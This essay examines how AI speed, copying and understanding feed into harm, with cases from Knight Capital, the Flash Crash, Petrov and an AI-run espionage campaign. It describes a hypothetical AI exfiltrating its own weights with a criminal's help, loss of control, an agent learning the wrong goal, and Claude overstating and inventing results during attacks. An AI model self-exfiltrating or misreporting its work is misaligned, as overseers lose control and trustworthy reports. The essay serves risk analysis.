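# How Speed, Copying and Understanding Contribute to the Harm Advanced AI Could Do

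## The three features and the question about them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that match or exceed skilled people across a wide range of mental work. The worry that such systems could do great harm is about as old as the field. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all early figures in computing, raised the possibility that people might lose control of them. Experts still disagree about how seriously to take this worry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 specialists, records that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the abilities needed to cause them, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

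Accounts of how advanced AI would cause harm rely on three features: AI systems can think and act faster than people, they can run as many copies on many machines, and they may understand the world well enough to plan. Writers often mention these features together, although a machine can have some without the others. Pocket calculators do arithmetic faster than any accountant, exist in millions of copies and understand nothing, and people don't fear them. Computer viruses also understand nothing, but they have done real damage. The question is what each feature adds to the capacity for harm, and whether speed and copying are enough without understanding.

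### Models, weights, copies and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces an output, such as an answer or a label. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers train a network instead of writing out rules for its behaviour. They run it on a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to reduce errors in the output.

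Each connection strength is a number, usually called a weight. A trained model consists of its weights, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Copying the finished weights costs far less because it repeats none of the training. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them.

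A model's weights are stored in a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto computer chips and runs it. A copy is one running instance of the model. An operator with enough chips can run many copies at once from the same weights, each working on a different task.

An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to complete a task. Software around the model carries out the actions its output calls for, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. It then feeds the result back to the model as the next input, repeating this until the task ends. Some agents also hand parts of a task to other agents. A chatbot's bad advice takes effect only when a person follows it, whereas software may act on an agent's bad output directly. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that agents pose a heightened risk, because people have less chance to step in before a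 failure causes harm.

### Three routes to harm

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system could come to cause a given harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how a developer builds one for deliberate misuse. The developer asks what the system can do, who might want to use it to cause harm and how they would use it, then works out a realistic path to that harm and estimates the damage. The developer then uses the threat model to decide which abilities to test for.

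A hacker who wants to shut down a water company needs access to a capable model, a flaw in the company's software, code that exploits the flaw, and enough knowledge of the pumps and valves to make them fail. Each requirement raises separate questions about the three features. Would a faster system shorten the search for a flaw? Would a thousand copies find more flaws? Would either speed or copying help the hacker learn how to make the pumps fail?

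Threat models for AI mostly follow one of three routes: accident, misuse by people, and loss of control.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm. Shah and colleagues call such cases mistakes. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power outage. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or from systems that work against their developers, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. They concede that such engineering has a good record with human mistakes partly because the threshold for "severe" is high.

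Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the system's help, and it already happens. Bengio and colleagues document scams, fraud and blackmail that use AI-generated material, and report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and they say it would require three factors. The system must have abilities that could defeat human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computers or authority to make payments.

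The harmful tendency need not involve malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that place and getting the coin had earned the same score throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from the score which one the agent had learned to do.

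Real cases can combine these routes. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that works against its developer and recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

Other authors divide the subject differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists schemes with two, three and four headings, and one that sorts dangers by whether they arise before or after a system goes into use and whether the cause is inside or outside the system. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has four headings: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. All but races are close to misuse, accident and loss of control, and the three-way division has no place for races. Shah and colleagues call the missing class structural risks, meaning harms that arise from interactions among many people,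 organisations and AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. Competitive pressures can also contribute to the other kinds of harm. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they can worsen the problem of systems with wrong goals by rewarding rushed releases.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The best-known attempt to separate speed, numbers and depth of thought is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms that a mind far beyond the human level could take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general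 fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, and Bostrom compares this gap to the one between people and other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can get better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

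The guide gives an example to show that speed and numbers are not interchangeable. A person who worked at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding workers helps when a task splits into parts that they can do at the same time, though communication between them reduces the gain. But a group can also bring together people with different knowledge and approaches.

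Quality can also vary independently of speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose making AI safer by restricting its hardware, but they warn that a machine limited to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

Bostrom did not think the differences would last. The three forms differ in what he called direct reach, the tasks each is good at in its own right. But their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast enough mind might spend its extra thinking time designing a smarter one. Shah and colleagues make the related claim that systems with no more than present human abilities could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish if they were run at much larger scale and speed.

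Bostrom's speed form corresponds to speed of thought, which is how much reasoning a system completes per hour of calendar time, compared with a person. His collective form corresponds roughly to copying, and his quality form corresponds even more roughly to understanding.

His forms leave out another aspect of speed, which is how soon a system acts after something happens, compared with how soon people can notice and step in. This reaction speed doesn't require intelligence. A fuse, for example, cuts the current long before anyone in the house could reach the switch.

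Copying also covers more than Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence. A thousand copies working on a thousand unrelated tasks do not add up to one superior mind. Bostrom lists easy duplication among the advantages of digital minds, but self-replication is not one of his three forms. A program self-replicates when it puts working copies of itself on other machines by its own actions, as simple computer worms do.

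Authors also disagree about what a collective must outperform to count as a superintelligence. Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do badly at many things that one person does easily, such as holding a conversation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a superintelligence as a system more capable than large human organisations, and lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four ways such a system might arise.

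The match between quality and understanding is the weakest. Quality superintelligence means thought beyond human reach, whereas a system might need only an ordinary engineer's grasp of a power grid to damage one. The word "understanding" also has two senses. Conscious understanding is the grasp of meaning that, according to the philosopher John Searle, only a conscious mind can have. Working understanding is an internal model of how things depend on one another that is good enough to predict the effects of actions in new situations. Whether speed and copying are enough for harm without understanding depends on which sense is meant.

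Definitions in the field tend to avoid the question of consciousness. In 1998, Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences. Bengio and colleagues define the abilities relevant to loss of control, including deception and planning, purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

### What "contributes to harm" can mean

A feature can be necessary for harm, sufficient for it, a multiplier of it, or a brake on it. A fire illustrates the differences. Fuel is necessary because nothing burns without it. A sufficient condition would cause the fire with nothing else added, so fuel is not sufficient, since logs can sit in a shed for years without burning. Wind is a multiplier because it spreads a fire that is already burning but does nothing to unlit logs. Rain is a brake because it makes a fire less likely or smaller.

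The same distinctions appear throughout the literature on AI, though seldom under these names. Bengio and colleagues treat ability, tendency and opportunity as each necessary for loss of control, and say explicitly that ability alone is not sufficient. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a class of "risk amplifiers", which make every category of risk both more likely and more severe. These are multipliers of two separate quantities, since a condition can raise the chance of a harm without making it more severe, or the reverse.

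Some invented numbers show how a multiplier works. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a million tasks, on average, and one copy completes 100 tasks a day. That copy would cause harm about once in 27 years. If it worked ten times as fast, the interval would fall to under three years. Ten thousand copies at the original speed would cause harm about once a day. But if the agent never did anything harmful, the rate would stay at zero regardless of its speed or the number of copies.

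A brake reduces harm, but it belongs among the ways of contributing because the same feature can increase harm on one route and reduce it on another. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for accidents, and their power-grid example suggests why. An agent that understood the grid better would have known about the maintenance and not overloaded the line. But a saboteur could use the same understanding to choose which line to overload.

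## Faster thinking and what holds it back

A computer's parts work millions of times faster than the cells of a brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that a nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor performs about two billion steps, ten million times as many. He adds that nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres a second.

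### From signal speed to speed of thought

Neither ratio measures how fast a model reasons. A single processor step does a tiny part of the work of a thought, as does a single firing of a nerve cell, but a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working in parallel. Language models produce text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. For each token, the computer runs the network again, which takes billions of calculations in a large model. It normally has to finish one token before starting the next, because each new token becomes part of the input for the one after it.

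Tokens or words per second are therefore a better measure. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, a model that produces 100 tokens a second writes 4,500 words a minute, about 30 times as fast as a person talks. But speed of thought depends on how much reasoning the model does in that time, and it may use more words than a person to work through the same problem. If it uses ten times as many, it is only three times as fast.

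Forecasts of how fast future AI systems will think vary widely. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected in 2023 that a leading model in 2030 would think about five times as fast as a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He gives this figure as part of his definition and does not derive it from measurements. He is also inconsistent about the speed, later writing that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, imagining them taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. The choice between these numbers matters less than his caveat that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold the system back.

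### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering shows how much that caveat can cost. Gene Amdahl, a designer of large computers at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job soon stops helping, because the remaining parts take up nearly all the time. The rule is usually written as

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

where f is the share of the original working time that speeds up, k is how many times faster that share goes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Take a project that lasts 100 days, with 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for deliveries and laboratory results. A mind that works 100 times as fast does the thinking in half a day. The project still takes 50.5 days, so it goes about twice as fast.

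| Share of the work that speeds up | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking in no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

It hardly matters which end of Amodei's range is right for a job that is half waiting, but a job that is 99% thinking would go nine times as fast at the low end and 50 times as fast at the high end. How much speed of thought adds to a particular danger therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking.

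The formula applies only to a worker who can already do the job. A dog's mind would not prove a theorem at any speed. The formula also holds the mix of work fixed, but people who can suddenly think faster may plan more carefully and run fewer experiments.

### Planning faster than the defenders

In some threat models, an AI uses faster thinking to out-plan its human opponents. This differs from reacting faster, which requires no planning. Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million geniuses appears, able to think ten times as fast as people do. If an attacker needs one minute to work out a plan and a defender needs ten, the attacker can compare ten plans while the defender makes one, and can prepare answers to the defender's likely moves. None of the ten plans has to be cleverer than one a person could make.

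Attackers also have to wait for things. A fast system trying to shut down a water company could read the pump manuals in seconds, but it might spend a week waiting for an employee to open a message. Amodei answers the objection that such systems have no bodies by saying that they could take over existing robots and self-driving cars or speed up robotics research, and that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. These are good reasons to think a system could get physical work done, but they do less to show that it could do so quickly, since people who run errands for a machine work at human speed.

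Defenders can use fast models too, which shrinks the attacker's advantage in thinking time. The outcome then depends more on what each side has to wait for. A defender who must test a repair before installing it on working pumps may still be slower than the attacker.

### AI research that speeds itself up

In a second threat model, AI systems use their speed to build better AI systems, as in Bostrom's example of a fast mind that designs a smarter one. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

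The process could shorten the time people have to test each generation and correct its faults, though it would cause no damage by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks grow.

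*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" come might not happen. Its economic model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to train an equally good AI model with less computing power. By one measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026. Two feedback loops affect further gains. In the first, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and in most industries they become harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms.

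The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. To get the total feedback, the economists multiply the links of the second loop and add the first:

total feedback = (effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on model capability) × (effect of model capability on new discoveries)

If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with no additional researchers or computing power. If it is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it is below 1, growth gradually slows. With invented values of 0.4 for the first loop and 0.5 and 0.8 for the links of the second, the total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If models became more useful in research and the last value rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would keep accelerating. Progress could therefore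 slow even at a laboratory that had automated all its research, if new ideas became hard enough to find.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the field is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents came into use, and they think this figure is rising. Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about four for a gain of 15%.

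Several shortages could weaken the loop. Models may lack the judgement to choose promising research questions, which leaves that work to a limited number of people. Experiments and the models that plan them both need computing power. High-quality training data could also run short. In a research note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, two of the economists call their calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One of them had earlier compared AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). The paper notes that many observers saw agents taking only the low-hanging fruit. Such robots speed up the start of the harvest but leave the high branches, the harder research, to people.

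### What Anthropic and METR found in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than faster growth in computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with a new model), the company again found no sustained doubling due to AI. It did find some acceleration, by a factor of at least 1.5 according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

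METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after about 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. In a passage that Zvi quotes, its researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. They attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they consider this number highly uncertain.

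Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work.

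Cotra estimates that doubling the speed of overall progress would require research labour to speed up roughly tenfold. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding those improvements takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, a fourfold increase in labour only doubles the rate of discovery, and a ninefold increase triples it. The tenfold estimate also allows for easy ideas running out sooner. Amdahl's law gives a similar result, since making 56% of a job ten times as fast doubles the speed of the whole.

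Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra notes that this matches her own figure, which she calls very uncertain. According to Infobae, METR's researchers gave the polls little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company.

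The volume of code is another clue. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) cautions that this does not mean eight times as much research, but he calculates that a researcher's total output must have more than doubled. As a comment on his post explains, code output could at most have doubled if coding had taken half of researchers' time and the other half had been a strict bottleneck. An eightfold rise would then mean that people had changed how they work, for instance by trying out more ideas in code. Kwa's calculation assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

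On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. The company said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

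Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and computing power stopped growing. Even a confirmed doubling would not answer that, because Anthropic's threshold concerns only how fast progress is going. METR's researchers saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but they were not confident in that finding either.

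Amodei has since proposed slowing the loop by law. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in late November that current AI cannot yet build its successor without people, and asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. This would add a fixed delay to every round of improvement, and faster thinking could not shorten it.

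### Thinking and experiment

The writer Kevin Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by itself. In his 2008 essay of that name, he argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things can't go faster than the biological processes they study. To find out whether a drug slows ageing, for example, researchers must wait for people or animals to age.

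In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from making discoveries to using them. They hold that the outside world limits how fast innovation can happen. Developers of self-driving cars needed years on real roads because some events are rare and mistakes while driving can kill. Organisations also take time to change. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around it, which took decades.

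The first of three main replies is that simulation can replace some experiments. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories assess the stockpile partly with computer models. But those models draw on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, and a simulation of something nobody has measured may be wrong.

An AI that reads quickly could also learn more from existing results. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while another described how fish oil affects the same properties of blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two. He proposed fish oil as a treatment without running an experiment, but finding out whether it helped patients took a clinical trial.

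Finally, laboratories can run many experiments at once. With a thousand dishes of cells, a laboratory can test a thousand compounds in the time it takes to test one. This works when the experiments are independent. It helps less when each depends on the result of the last, and it doesn't shorten a ten-year trial.

Amodei accepts much of Kelly's point. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That tenfold speed-up is at the low end of his range for how fast AI could think, and it relies on AI finding better experimental methods as well as thinking faster. Kelly's objection applies less to AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. Researchers can shorten the wait for a run to finish by using more chips or a more efficient design.

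### Two results from programming

Software is a good place to look for the limits on faster thinking, because so much of the work is thinking and typing. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would make the whole process 1.3 times as fast if coding took up about 36% of the effort behind a release, though more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding. Programmers also have to decide what to build, review the code and make sure that it works with everything else.

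The port of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code, went very differently. A port moves existing software to a new language or platform while keeping its behaviour the same. In July 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to complete a port of 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Nobody had to decide what the program should do, because the old version already did it. Automatic tests could check the new code as the AI produced it, so much less of the work had to wait for a person. But the speed depended on the years people had spent building the original program and the means of testing it.

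The difference matters for threat models because some steps of an attack resemble the port and others resemble a release. If the attacker has a copy of the water company's control software, a program can try thousands of inputs and record which ones make it crash. An AI system can do this part about as fast as the computers allow. The attacker will find it harder to test what happens to the pressure in an old pipe when three valves close at once. That requires either an accurate model of that particular network or a trial on the real one, where a failed attempt could alert the staff.

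## Acting faster than people can respond

The water company's staff can use an alert only if they notice it in time to prevent some of the damage. Their chances depend on how fast the attacker reacts, and a fast reaction need not involve any thought, as a fuse shows. A chess computer may search for several minutes before each move, but this endangers nobody because the position doesn't change while it searches.

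Reaction speed matters most when a process goes on doing damage until somebody stops it. The stopping time is how long people or safeguards need to notice the process, decide what to do and halt it. If the damage accumulates steadily, then

damage before the halt = damage per minute × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

The faster a process does damage, the more harm a delayed response allows. The formula underestimates the harm from processes that speed up, such as the Slammer worm of 2003, because each minute of delay then allows more damage than the one before.

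### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure. Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones, ran on eight servers. A technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on the old function.

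That function had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count, and nobody tested the old function again. It could no longer tell when an order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight first put its loss at $440 million before tax, while the SEC's order puts it at more than $460 million. Either figure works out to roughly $10 million a minute. This is an average, because Knight realised the loss on billions of dollars of shares it had never meant to buy or sell.

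At 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the error. It sent 97 of them, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw large positions building up when the market opened, and Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong. The company had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those servers too and increased the damage per minute.

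At the average rate of loss, a halt after five minutes would have limited the total to about $50 million. Slower trading would also have reduced the loss. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one wrong order every ten seconds, would have entered 270 of them in 45 minutes. The SEC says the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Here the program multiplied the loss by placing orders quickly, and it did no reasoning.

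### The Flash Crash

Knight's losses came from one firm's faulty program, but on 6 May 2010, programs at many firms reacted to one another. The main US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a joint report that September, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of its summary.

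At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total and tied to the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which the fund did partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts at once, so they soon began to sell. Their trading raised the total volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell by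 1.7% in about the same time.

The crash did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their shorter article, *‘Flash Crash’* (2017), adds that these traders tended to sell just before prices dropped, unlike traditional market makers. The same trading pattern had caused no crash on the previous three days, but it became dangerous when combined with a very large seller that ignored the price.

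At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, explained the mechanism to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. If the exchange's system calculates that the waiting stop orders would move the price too far, it stops matching buyers with sellers for a few seconds, while traders can still enter, change and cancel orders.

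The price steadied when trading resumed and rose about 4% over the next three minutes. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices climbed. The sale alone therefore cannot explain the fall, which also depended on how few buyers were left.

How much the pause helped is less certain. Duffy had an interest in praising his own exchange, and in his timeline buying resumed at the lowest price, apparently just before the pause began. He points out that many individual shares, which traded on exchanges without this mechanism, kept falling for minutes, but those shares also had fewer buyers to begin with. The official explanation of the crash is also disputed. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants did not believe the fund's sale had caused it.

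Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to study a market and form a considered view. If the pause helped, it probably did so by giving programs, and traders already at their screens, time to place new orders before the next sale.

### A false alarm and the idea of a flash war

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system, but he said he had been far from certain.

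Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* explains that the satellites' computers had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile engines. The article argues that an autonomous system given the same data would have fired. It also cites psychological research suggesting that people who think for less than a minute overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts.

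The claim about the autonomous system is overstated. Petrov's job was to report an attack, and others would have decided whether to launch. A designer could also have built an automatic system that waited for ground radar to confirm the satellites' warning, but would have had to think of that rule beforehand. A few minutes were enough for Petrov to use what he knew about how a country would start a nuclear war, which nobody had written into the warning system. But extra time doesn't guarantee a good decision. Knight's technicians had 45 minutes and made the fault worse.

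Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, connects the danger of false alarms with the lesson of the Flash Crash. In an article that CNAS (2018) excerpts, he warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another so quickly that a conflict escalates before commanders can stop it. Suppose a sensor error makes one side's patrol drones turn towards a border. The other side's defences classify this as an attack and jam the drones, which the first side's system is set to treat as the start of a war. Each system has followed its instructions, and the commanders learn what happened afterwards.

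Scharre expects armed forces to take this risk because of competition. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he compares war to stock trading, where people cannot step in within milliseconds. In her summary of the episode, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, cites Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made worse decisions but faster ones. A general who thinks automation is unwise may still adopt it if the alternative is losing.

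The comparison with markets is weakest on how such a conflict would end. In Chicago, one exchange could stop trading for everyone at once, so no trader lost anything by stopping first. Two armies have no such authority over them, and a side that pauses alone lets the other act unopposed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, which draws the same comparison, wants armed forces to adopt safeguards like those financial regulators introduced after 2010. Two rivals could agree on such safeguards in peacetime, but each would have to trust that the other's software would follow them in a crisis.

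Ships, troops and most missiles also need minutes or days to reach their targets, which leaves people some time to intervene. A flash war is therefore more plausible in cyberspace, or between drones and air defences that face each other at close range. Political leaders can also refuse to treat a clash between machines as a war. Still, Scharre's argument shows why the competition he describes would remove the time that Petrov used.

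### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Language models react far more slowly than trading programs but can still work faster than the people trying to catch them. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. The company calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

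Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. At its peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement originally said "thousands of requests per second", but the company corrected this the next day. A person couldn't send several requests per second by hand, but ordinary software has long been able to. The model could also choose many of the steps between requests, which previously took skilled people.

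In one stage described in the full report, the model worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and needed five to twenty minutes of a person's time. The attackers still made the decisions that mattered most to them, which took up a small part of the total time.

The attackers also had to check the model's claims. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since acting on false results wastes time and checking every result slows the attack. But this was how models behaved in 2025, and a more reliable model would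 need less checking.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Stopping at least some of the accounts therefore took days, while the model worked in seconds and hours. All of this information comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its own models but can see little of what attackers do with others.

Speed also matters before a break-in, because once a software flaw becomes public, defenders try to repair their systems before somebody exploits it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. If the water company needs 14 days to test and install a repair, and attackers need three days to exploit the flaw, its pumps are exposed for 11 days. If AI cut the attackers' time to one day, the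 pumps would be exposed for 13 days. If the company then cut its own time to four days, the exposure would fall to three days.

### Automatic brakes

Defenders can automate as well. A program that detects a fault and cuts the connection can reduce the time needed to stop an attack or accident from minutes to milliseconds, so the fastest ones need not cause the most damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on positions in the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million in under a second.

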